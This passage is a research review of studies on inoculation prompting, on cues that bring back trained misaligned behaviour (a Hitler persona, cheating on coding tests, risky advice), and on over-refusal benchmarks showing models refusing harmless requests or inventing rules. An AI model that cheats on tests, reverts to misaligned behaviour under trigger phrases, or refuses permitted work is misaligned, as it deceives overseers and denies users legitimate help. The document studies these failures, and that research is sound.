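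The effect was stronger in a second experiment. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When a question used that format, a model trained without inoculation said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without a system prompt, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction back in the prompt, they did so nearly 100% of the time, far more often than the models trained without inoculation.

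The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the training run. A different training instruction was much safer, because the persona returned only under prompts very close to that instruction. It is therefore hard to predict from one experiment how wide a range of cues will bring back the trained behaviour in another.

Training on a model's own answers reduced conditional misalignment. In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When that instruction was in the prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers cut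 it from the same examples. Anthropic's reinforcement learning has both features, which may be one reason inoculation worked well there, but none of these experiments tested for conditional misalignment after full reinforcement learning.

Other remedies, such as diluting the bad data, also leave cues that can trigger misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With the 90% mixture, the rate rose to 43.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. Conditional misalignment therefore justifies testing inoculated models more widely, but not preferring dilution to inoculation.

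### How much any change of context explains

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke raised a related objection in February 2026. If every training example begins with the same line, a model may tie everything it learns to that line, whatever the line says. Removing the line would then reduce the bad behaviour even if asking for the bad behaviour had no special effect. It would also reduce the behaviour the developer wanted.

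The October papers contain some evidence against the strongest version of this objection, that any fixed line would be enough. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string and the placebo did not prevent emergent misalignment, and Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions gave poor protection. But these controls don't rule out a smaller effect from having a fixed line, and some useful behaviour is lost. In GPT-4.1, for example, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals.

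*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative control. The researchers added an invented word to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. Before post-training, they trained it on documents about AI systems that misbehave in a mode named by this word and behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that mode.

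When the prompt didn't include the invented word, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same kind of system prompt but hadn't read the documents. The rates of broad misalignment were 17% and 41%, respectively. The system prompt alone did not help, which again counts against the strongest version of the objection.

But documents that described no bad behavior also helped. In one set, the word named a mode in which an AI relates every question to baking. In another, the mode changed nothing. On average, such documents reduced broad misalignment by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behavior. For risky advice itself, the reductions were 9 and 32 points. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from a change of context, since a model that has learned to treat a word as the name of a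 special mode may keep other behavior inside that mode too, but the content of the documents clearly adds to it.

Riché and Warncke recommend varying the wording of the instruction so that the model can't rely on one fixed line. O'Brien and colleagues followed this advice in their comparison with ordinary inoculation prompting, using 64 paraphrases. The ordinary method, which is simpler, reduced risky advice more than the invented word did and reduced broad misalignment about as much.

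### Leaving some examples without the request

If a model sees the useful behaviour only under a request for the bad one, it isn't trained to show the useful behaviour alone. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added that training with clean examples, which show the useful behaviour without the bad one. They assumed that a developer can confidently identify a few such examples. The clean examples were 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. They paired these examples with varied prompts that did not request the bad behaviour, and kept the request for all other examples.

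In six settings, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method reduced the bad behaviour more than ordinary inoculation did and kept more of the useful behaviour. The varied prompts were part of the reason. Repeating the same clean examples under the usual request also helped, but less. The shop could use the method if it had even a few polite emails that explained the delivery rules.

Bad examples mistakenly sorted into the clean group made the model misbehave more, but treating clean examples as bad did little harm. A developer should therefore leave any doubtful example out of the clean group.

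A model trained with inoculation, which asks for the bad behaviour during training, can still misbehave when a user asks it to. Africa and Holmes tested the method on Qwen3.6-27B, using Python examples that cheated on tests. The trained model cheated on 96% of new problems without inoculation and 5% with it. But when a user typed the training instruction or something close to it, the inoculated model cheated 76% of the time. The original model cheated 32% of the time under the same instructions, so the training had made it easier to misuse.

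### Labels that users can't type

In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, ordinary English words with associations similar to those of an invented word worked as cues. An invented word may therefore be no safer as a label than an English sentence, even though it has no ordinary meaning and users can't type it.

| System prompt, without the invented word | Risky advice | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
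| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| "You are an AI assistant in sandbox mode." | 38% | 27% |
| "You are an AI assistant in simulation mode." | 43% | 33% |
| "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave misalignment rates of 0% and 2%. Afterwards, "quarantine mode" brought misalignment back to roughly the level of the model that hadn't read the documents.

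Africa and Holmes instead created the new word by keeping the model's existing weights fixed and training only the numbers that represent the word, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour. They then used the word as the label during fine-tuning and included clean examples, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues had done. They deleted the word from the vocabulary before releasing the model, so nothing a user types can produce it.

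The experiments used three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After Qwen was trained on dangerous sports advice, typing the English instruction made 32% of its answers misaligned if the training label had been in English, but only 0.1% if the label had been the invented word. A new word without its own training protected less well. It started as a copy of the word "thing", and typing "thing" brought the bad behaviour back in two of the models.

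The invented word hides the behaviour but does not remove it. The dangerous advice returned when Africa and Holmes restored the word. The method also failed to prevent harassment or agreement with wrong answers, both of which appeared without any label. OLMo, one of the three models, also lost part of the useful behaviour.

An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, can also replace the English instruction. Riché and colleagues proposed this in 2026 and reported that it created fewer surprising cues. When Africa and Holmes tried it on the sports advice, the English instruction became a weaker cue in two of the three models, but the models lost the useful behaviour they were supposed to learn.

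### What happens when a prompt negates the label

O'Brien and colleagues also tested negating a trained label. They had used reinforcement learning to teach models to give dangerous advice, with the invented word in the system prompt. They then changed the system prompt to say that the model was *not* in the mode named by the word.

The three prompts in this experiment correspond closely to the absent, mentioned and prohibited conditions. The models rarely gave harmful answers when the prompt left the word out, but often did when it placed them in the mode. Under the negated prompt, none of the models from the three training runs behaved as if the word were absent. One misbehaved on both sets of test questions, another still gave dangerous advice but was less misaligned on the broader questions, and the third misbehaved at a moderate rate on both.

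The negated prompt therefore backfired. The "not" helped in two of the runs, but didn't cancel the effect of naming the mode. We would expect this if the word had become a cue. However, one negated sentence and three runs are too few to show how common the failure is.

Experiments with English labels suggest the same. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues had trained to "adopt an unexpected character" called themselves Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could make models misaligned if they had been trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. In both cases the prompt shared words with the one used in training but had the opposite meaning.

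The meaning of a label can matter surprisingly little during training as well. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers under an instruction to love owls, then trained another copy on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Adding "You love owls" to the training prompts prevented the rise, and so did starting the prompts with "You hate owls," but a prompt about loving birds did not. The owl preference may be a special case, because the training text contained only numbers.

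A prompt that mentions the invented mode contains no dangerous advice for the model to copy, whereas a ban on "Paris" contains the banned word itself. The model must therefore have learned in training to connect the mode's label with dangerous advice. In the reinforcement learning runs, the label appeared only in sentences that placed the model in the mode. The earlier documents described normal behavior outside the mode, but training never rewarded the model for behaving well after reading that it was not in the mode.

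If that is the cause, practice with negated labels should help. Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave models this practice by pairing some clean examples with negations of the training instruction. The bad behavior became less common under every kind of prompt they tested that didn't request it, but it was still more common than in models trained only on clean examples. In the trivia experiment, GPT-4.1 also handled the opposite instruction correctly after training on its own answers. A prompt asking for right answers produced no misalignment, though the original instruction still did.

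## Benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful

Training can make a word trigger refusal as well as bad behavior. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *OR-Bench* cites a 2023 Hacker News thread about Claude 2.1 refusing this request.

Rules in a prompt can cause such refusals too, but most benchmarks of over-refusal test finished models without added rules. Benchmark scores don't show why a model refuses, so the best evidence about causes comes from experiments that test a model before and after safety training.

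### Matched questions and how to judge the answers

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early benchmark. It has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, all written by hand. The unsafe questions are safe ones changed as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The safe questions come in ten types, which look dangerous for different reasons. Some use a word with a second meaning, as in "a can of coke". Others have a harmless target (gutting a fish) or setting (building a weapon in Minecraft), or ask about definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters.

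Two of the researchers read each answer and sorted it into one of three classes. A model fully complies if it explains how to stop the Python process, even badly. It fully refuses if it only suggests waiting for the program to finish, because it offers an alternative without answering the question. It partially refuses if it says that it can't help with killing but then gives the right command.

The benchmark includes unsafe questions because a model could get a perfect score on the safe ones by answering everything. Mistral-7B refused fewer than 2% of the safe questions, at least in part, but only 36% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused all of the unsafe questions and about 60% of the safe ones. Among these models, all of which are now old, GPT-4 did best, refusing 99.5% of the unsafe questions and 8.4% of the safe ones.

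Reading answers by hand is slow, so many later studies search them for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". When someone asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about it, and the search counted the answer as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge. It ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human readers but missed most partial refusals.

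A program that detects harmful content is unsuitable for scoring these benchmarks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal to answer a harmless question contains nothing harmful, so such a program labels it safe.

### Larger and longer tests

*OR-Bench* replaced handwriting with an automated process, which produced 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy:

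1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests.
2. It rewrote each one as five prompts that should sound alarming but have harmless answers.
3. Three other models voted on whether each new prompt was safe.
4. If they voted against a prompt, another lightly restricted model answered it, and the prompt stayed in if the judges found the answer safe.

The benchmark also has about 600 harmful prompts and a hard set of roughly 1,000 harmless ones. At least three leading models of the time had refused each prompt in the hard set, so it makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set but 73% of the full one.

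Selecting prompts that models refuse may also select prompts that they *should* refuse. *OR-Bench* estimates that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,440 prompts, more than the hard set contains. Most of the hard set is probably harmless, but a perfect score on it may not be desirable.

Among the 32 models in the study, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Most of the models differed more in how readily they refused overall than in how well they distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

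In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended *XSTest* with XSB, a benchmark of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types. XSB marks the words most likely to cause a refusal. Its new types include requests to translate an alarming sentence and harmless statements of strong emotion, such as wanting to burn every memory of someone. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts at least in part, and 81% of the unsafe ones. Llama-3.3 refused 5.4% and 84%, respectively.

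A second benchmark, MS-XSB, puts prompts in longer conversations. It has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each, and most of the prompts would be unsafe without the scenario. In one scenario, a student of German asks for translations of sentences, and the first is about buying weapons on the dark web. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20.

Yuan and colleagues think the model's answers gradually drift away from the scenario. But the model saw the scenario only on the first turn. On later turns, it saw only the new prompt and up to four of its own latest answers. By the sixth turn, its context may have contained nothing that explained why the request was harmless, so some of these refusals could be reasonable responses to missing information.

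### Where current models stand

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six production models on several of these benchmarks in August 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The first three columns of figures are for harmless prompts, while HarmBench contains harmful ones.

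| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench hard set | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

*XSTest* hardly distinguishes these models any more, since the one that refused most often refused only seven of 250 questions. The models still differ on the harder sets. Haiku 4.5 refused about five times as much of the *OR-Bench* hard set as Opus 5 did, but it also refused far more of HarmBench. All three companies have since released stronger models.

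The figures for Opus 5 understate how often users would get no answer, because they count only refusals that the model wrote. Anthropic also runs a classifier, a separate program that can stop a request before or during the answer. It blocked another 17.4% of the *OR-Bench* hard set and 34.6% of HarmBench. In total, users would have got no answer to about 24% of the harmless prompts and 94% of the harmful ones. Retraining the model would not correct the classifier's mistakes.

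Searching for refusal phrases still gives inaccurate refusal rates for newer models. Over all the prompts in the study, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase search but 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. The search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because the model worded them conversationally.

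A model with a low score on *XSTest* may still refuse harmless requests in specialist work. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 42% of the time. There were only 12 such prompts, each asked five times. Both models refused everything in the benchmark's other tiers, so Sonnet at least separated some of the benign prompts from the rest. Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing in any tier.

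Models also refuse some requests in tests that have little to do with safety. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models can simulate an environment in text. Claude Opus 5 refused one *XSTest* question but 64% of *GlobeBench* items, and nearly all of the *GlobeBench* refusals came with a notice about restricted cyber content. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the *GlobeBench* items.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models chose between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure outcome first. The order of two options can't make a request harmful, so something about the wording must have caused the refusals. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never refused in the same study.

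### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Röttger and colleagues suggested that models learn crude rules such as "killing means refuse" because words like "kill" appear mostly in harmful requests during safety training. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, developed this idea and tested it. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pretend to be satisfied customers:

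1. Safety training pairs the request with a refusal.
2. The training makes refusal more likely after everything in the request. That includes the deception, but also "create a video", "endorse my product" and even "Can you help me".
3. Later, a user asks for help with an honest product video. The harmless cues are still there, and they can trigger a refusal without the deception.

Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers. To find them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The last version of the cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

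Researchers trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything, to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones helpfully. Before this training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless versions of the harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 71% of them, 71% of the closest rewrites, 64% of the next closest and 45% of the most distant. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless questions the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal activity than the ones it answered.

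The decline with distance fits the explanation, but 45% is still a high refusal rate for requests that have little in common with the training data. One version of the training also made the model refuse 96% of grade-school math problems. These are as unrelated to the target as the toy shop's delivery questions were, so resemblance can't be the main cause in that case.

The result was cleaner with reinforcement learning, after which the same starting model answered all the math problems but refused 98% of the *OR-Bench* hard set. We would expect this if refusals spread from one request to others that resemble it.

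Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the spread mathematically. If training teaches a model to refuse a request *x*, the change in its probability of refusing another request *x′* is roughly

Δ*P*(refuse | *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*),

where *K* measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests respond to changes in its weights. When *K* is large, a training step that affects one request also affects the other. In a small Qwen model, *K* was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and ordinary safety training didn't reduce it. The model's refusals of both therefore rose together.

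If particular words trigger refusals, removing them should reduce refusals. Yuan and colleagues tested this on XSB. Llama-3-8B complied with 88.4% of the safe prompts as written, 91.5% when told to ignore the alarming word, and 96.8% when another model had reworded the prompt to avoid it. Rewording worked better than the instruction for all four models they tested, perhaps because the instruction repeats the word. Both methods also made the models comply with more unsafe prompts. With either one, Llama-3-8B's compliance with these rose from 65% to about 68%.

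### Harmless near misses in training

A model that has seen "kill" only in requests it should refuse has no reason to learn that "kill a Python process" is different. The obvious remedy is to train it on harmless near misses with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues did this with their harmless versions of the harmful training requests. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general training set. These are the refusal rates for the uncensored Llama 3 model:

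| Training | Harmful (JailbreakBench) | Harmless (JailbreakBench) | OR-Bench hard set | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 17% | 0% |
| Refusals and ordinary requests | 100% | 96% | 99.8% | 96% |
| Refusals and near misses | 97% | 56% | 59% | 1% |

The near misses ended the refusals of math problems with little loss of safety, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. The loss of safety was greater with reinforcement learning, where the near misses cut refusals on the *OR-Bench* hard set from 98% to 57% but also cut refusals on a separate set of harmful requests from 92% to 75%.

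Models seem to learn more from near misses than from distant examples, as with Winston's arches. When Xue and colleagues replaced the near misses with their more distant rewrites, refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 92% to about 96%.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, studied the boundary between requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer within a single topic. A civics tutor, for example, might have to refuse to write targeted political propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals alone cut its unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks from 26% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals on the safe *XSTest* questions from 2% to 74%.

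They then turned harmful training requests into pairs on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. For the main comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless requests, with the model's own answers, to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

Lu and colleagues used look-alikes before ordinary safety training instead of during it. Their method, contrastive refinement, trains the model to represent 250 harmless look-alikes differently from 500 harmful requests in a middle layer. If this stage lowers *K*, learning to refuse the harmful requests should affect the look-alikes less. *OR-Bench* is a fairer test of the method than *XSTest* because the look-alikes came from *XSTest*.

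A harmless request can also look like an attack because of its form. People often try to get around a model's safety training with long role-play or hypothetical scenarios, and developers train models to refuse harmful requests presented this way. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained a model to refuse the attacks that had most often worked on it, then repeated the training with equal numbers of harmless requests in the same style.

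The table compares each remedy with similar safety training that lacks it. For the last two remedies, the column for harmful requests gives the share that got no harmful answer, counting both refusals and safe replies.

| Remedy | Model | Harmful requests refused or handled safely | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Qwen3-8B | 92% → 88% | 33% → 4% |
| Contrastive refinement | Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% |
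| Harmless requests framed like attacks | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98% → 95% | 84% → 49% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which remedy is best. In each row, refusals of harmless requests fell much more than safety did. For the matched pairs, *d′*, which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, rose from 1.84 to 2.89, so the model became better at telling them apart, not just less ready to refuse. But these requests were all about political persuasion, and the program that judged refusals had also helped to select the training data.

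Lu and colleagues got a similar but smaller gain when they put the same look-alikes into ordinary safety training. The model then refused 47% of *OR-Bench*, compared with 29% after contrastive refinement. Separating the groups in advance therefore seems to reduce refusals more than the extra examples do alone. The drawback was that another model preferred the refined model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time.

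Before any of this training, the original model refused 22% of the harmless requests framed like attacks and gave no harmful answer to 88.5% of the attacks. If we treat every safe reply as a refusal, *d′* was about 1.96 for the original model, 1.05 after training on attacks alone and 1.66 after training on both attacks and harmless requests. When Gupta and colleagues chose the attacks at random instead of taking the most successful ones, training on both gave a *d′* of 1.94. Adding the harmless examples restored most or all of the lost *d′*, but the model ended up no better than the original at telling an attack from a harmless role-play, and it was safer mainly because it refused more.

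## Prompt experiments on rules that spread to harmless requests

A developer who can't retrain a model can still give it rules in the system prompt. Suppose the toy shop adds "do not discuss weapons" to its assistant's instructions, and the assistant then stops answering questions about water pistols. To check whether the rule is the cause, the shop has to keep the same model and change only the prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth did this, but all their safe requests looked sensitive, so they couldn't show how far the extra refusals extend. Other experiments from 2026 partly address this, although most test broad safety rules rather than a ban on one topic.

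### From a one-sentence reminder to a rulebook

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave three small Qwen3 models the same requests under several system prompts. One prompt had no safety text. Another reminded the model that it could not answer questions that violate the law, regulations or its own safety policies. A third let the model look up rules in a document with 107 entries, on subjects from violence to privacy, whenever it suspected a problem. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B:

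| System prompt | Harmful requests handled safely | OR-Bench hard set refused | XSTest safe questions refused | Average refused, five harmless sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety text | 65.7% | 19.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| One-sentence reminder | 77.9% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| Rules to consult | 92.8% | 79.2% | 10.4% | 23.4% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt doubled refusals on the *OR-Bench* hard set, and giving the model access to the rules nearly doubled them again. Refusals also rose at both steps in the larger models, with Qwen3-14B going from 15.6% to 46.9% to 80.6%.

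The rules also made the model much safer, so losing some answers to harmless requests may be acceptable. Whether the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones depends on which harmless requests we count. If we treat every safe reply as a refusal, *d′*, which measures this ability, falls from 1.25 to 0.97 and then to 0.65 on the hard set. Averaged over all five harmless sets, it goes from 1.95 to 1.92 and then to 2.18. The hard set was chosen from prompts that models refuse, so it exaggerates the effect most users would notice.

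The look-up prompt and the reminder differ in their level of detail, but the look-up prompt also gives the model a tool and asks it to be helpful and to analyze whether a suspicious request is really harmful. Refusals rose despite these instructions. Wang and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes made up rules and wrote as if they had looked them up, so the document may not account for every refusal.

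One further prompt listed the names of 21 forbidden categories, and another included three rules retrieved from the document. With both, the models tended to match harmless requests to a category or rule that didn't apply, and then refuse them. The design of the prompts may encourage this mistake. The list has no category for harmless requests, so the closest match for a question about water pistols is "Violence & Weapons". The retrieval prompt always includes three rules, even if none of them is relevant.

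The clearest example of the mistake comes from a model that was trained to reason from safety rules rather than given them in a prompt. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", it reasoned that beating her could be a way to belittle her, classified the question as harassment and discrimination, and refused to answer.

A model can have access to detailed rules without refusing this often. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to use the look-up tool, it handled 98.9% of harmful requests safely and refused only 6.0% of the hard set. However, the training data included harmless prompts from *OR-Bench* itself. On *XSTest*, refusals fell only from 10.4% to 7.6%.

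### Where the extra refusals fall

If a rule spreads by resemblance, it should increase refusals of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, but not of unrelated requests. The Qwen3-4B results fit this fairly well. With the rules available, the model answered 97% of grade-school math problems correctly, so it refused at most 3% of them.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of refusal in *Beyond the Prompt*, which compares defenses against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). One defense, Self-Reminder, adds a short safety message to the prompt. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, it raised refusals of safe *XSTest* questions from 12.2% to 20.6%, but average refusals of science, math and programming tasks only from zero to 0.9%. The *XSTest* percentages are consistent with a set of 180 questions, which would make the increase about 15 refusals.

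Another model in the same study, Dream-7B, showed nearly the opposite. Its *XSTest* refusals barely changed (28.3% without the reminder, 27.5% with it), while its refusals of math problems rose from 2.2% to 6.7%. Both models are diffusion models, which fill in many words in parallel instead of writing from left to right, so the results may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same reminder on ordinary older open models, along with PriorityGoal, an instruction to put safety first. Their unrelated requests were 1,000 safe questions from real users. The table shows full refusals for the four models with results for both instructions.

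| Model | XSTest, no defense | XSTest, reminder | XSTest, safety first | User questions, no defense | User questions, reminder | User questions, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8% | 9.6% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.8% | 3.2% | 16.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

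Phi-3.5-Mini is the clearest case of refusals spreading to harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. When instructed to put safety first, it refused 20 times as many of these look-alikes but slightly fewer ordinary questions. Qwen2-7B refused fewer look-alikes under either instruction, so a developer can't predict the effect from the wording alone.

Self-Defend, a stricter defense, has the model check whether a request is harmful before answering it. Under Self-Defend, Mistral-7B refused 81% of the *XSTest* questions and 68% of the ordinary ones.

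There is less evidence on newer models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) asked three models 100 harmless but sensitive questions at each of three prompt lengths. They then added a system prompt telling the models to consider whether the information in front of them could be harmful when combined. Complete refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.3% in GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% in GPT-oss-20b. In GPT-4.1 they fell from 3.3% to 1.7%, a difference of about five replies. The test had no unrelated questions, so we can't tell whether the instruction affected only questions that resembled harmful ones or made the models more reluctant in general. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then.

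### Examples in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that puts sample safe replies in the prompt, as a developer might do to make a rule clearer. On *XSTest*, it raised full refusals from 6.8% to 11.7% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 0.8% to 3.6% in Phi-3.5-Mini, from 0.4% to 2.4% in Mistral-7B and from 6.4% to 7.2% in Gemma-2-9B, but lowered them from 8.0% to 6.4% in Qwen2-7B.

The samples also slightly raised refusals of ordinary user questions, by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points in the five models with reported figures. The safety instructions in the table mostly didn't raise these refusals. The samples may have this effect because a sample reply that declines one request primes the model to decline the next, whatever it is about.

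Zhang and colleagues did not vary the samples, and no published experiment seems to have kept a rule fixed while changing its forbidden examples. The shop could test this by illustrating "do not discuss weapons" with a rifle and a grenade in one prompt and an air pistol in another. An air pistol is much more like a water pistol than a rifle or grenade is, so it might lead the assistant to refuse more questions about toys. It might also mark the boundary better, as near misses do in training, especially if the prompt showed a permitted water pistol beside it.

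### An earlier refusal left in the conversation

A model's own refusal also stays in the prompt as the conversation continues. If it works like a sample reply, a model that has just declined a request should be more likely to decline the next. Jordan tested this with nine models and 60 pairs of requests. The larger request in each pair asked the model to rank every institution of some type by a fault, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. The smaller one asked only for the model's opinion on which institution had the fault.

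Each model received the smaller request on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, or after the larger request, which it nearly always declined. The table shows how often five of the models complied with the smaller request.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
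| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Compared with asking directly, the earlier refusal raised compliance by 36.5 points in Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harmless question lowered Gemini's compliance by slightly more, so the refusal may not have caused Gemini's drop, even though the drop looks like a refusal spreading to a milder request.

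Jordan uses the direct request as the baseline, which makes sense for testing whether a user gains anything by asking for too much first. The harmless question is a better baseline for testing whether refusals spread because, like the refusal, it adds an earlier exchange to the conversation. Compared with the harmless question, the refusal didn't lower compliance in any of the nine models.

The models may have complied more with the smaller request because it seemed modest beside the larger one. To check this, Jordan also had the models decline a large request on an unrelated topic. Compared with asking directly, this raised compliance only in Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by 16.8 and 10.7 points, and significantly lowered it in five other models. All nine models complied more when the refused request was a larger version of the one that followed. The contrast therefore seems to raise compliance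 in every model, while the effect of having just refused something depends on the model.

These requests are also a poor test of over-refusal because they ask for contestable opinions. A model that won't name the worst institution of some type may be showing good judgment. Jordan also tested requests from public benchmarks that each of six models refused only some of the time. An earlier refusal didn't significantly raise compliance in any model, and in Opus 5 compliance fell by 13.3 points. Many of these requests came from benchmarks of harmless prompts, so they are closer to the toy shop's problem, but the models answered each one only once per condition.

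### Preferences that spread beyond their occasion

Rules about style can spread just as safety rules do. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," which a model might apply to every email or every answer. They wrote or generated 100 pieces of feedback, each meant only for certain situations, and put each one in a prompt for Mistral-7B with an instruction to apply it only where relevant.

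On relevant requests, they scored how much better the new answer followed the feedback than the model's original answer did, on a scale from −1 to 1. On other requests, where nothing should have changed, they measured the size of the change in either direction. The averages were 0.68 on relevant requests and 0.50 on the others. Chance differences between two answers would also raise the second figure, but one of their trained models scored only 0.13 on the same measure, so chance probably explains little of the 0.50.

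When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, it became less responsive to the feedback on both kinds of request. The change on other requests fell to 0.25, but the score on relevant requests also fell, to 0.40. Training that included look-alike requests with their original answers unchanged was more selective, with a score of 0.56 on relevant requests and a change of 0.15 on the others.

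Mistral-7B is now an old model, but newer ones have a similar problem with preferences stored between conversations. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tested whether models apply a user's stored preferences when writing to other people in settings where those preferences would be inappropriate. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them most often. Neither reasoning nor prompting the models to be selective fully solved the problem.

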